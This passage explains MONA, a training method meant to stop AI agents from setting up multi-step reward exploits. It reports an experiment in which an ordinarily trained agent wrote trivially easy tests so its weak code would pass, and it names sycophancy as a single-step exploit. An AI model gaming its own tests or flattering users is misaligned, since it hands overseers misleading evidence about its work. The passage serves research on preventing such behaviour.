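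Farquhar and colleagues change what the system learns from instead of tuning its distance from the prior. Their method, MONA, trains an agent to maximize only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. Training therefore gives the agent no incentive to set up an exploit that would raise its reward in later steps.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote trivially easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better code, so a developer choosing between them by that reward would have chosen the agent that wrote worse code.

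MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It also stops the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Because it rules out these strategies, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they thought could do only limited harm.
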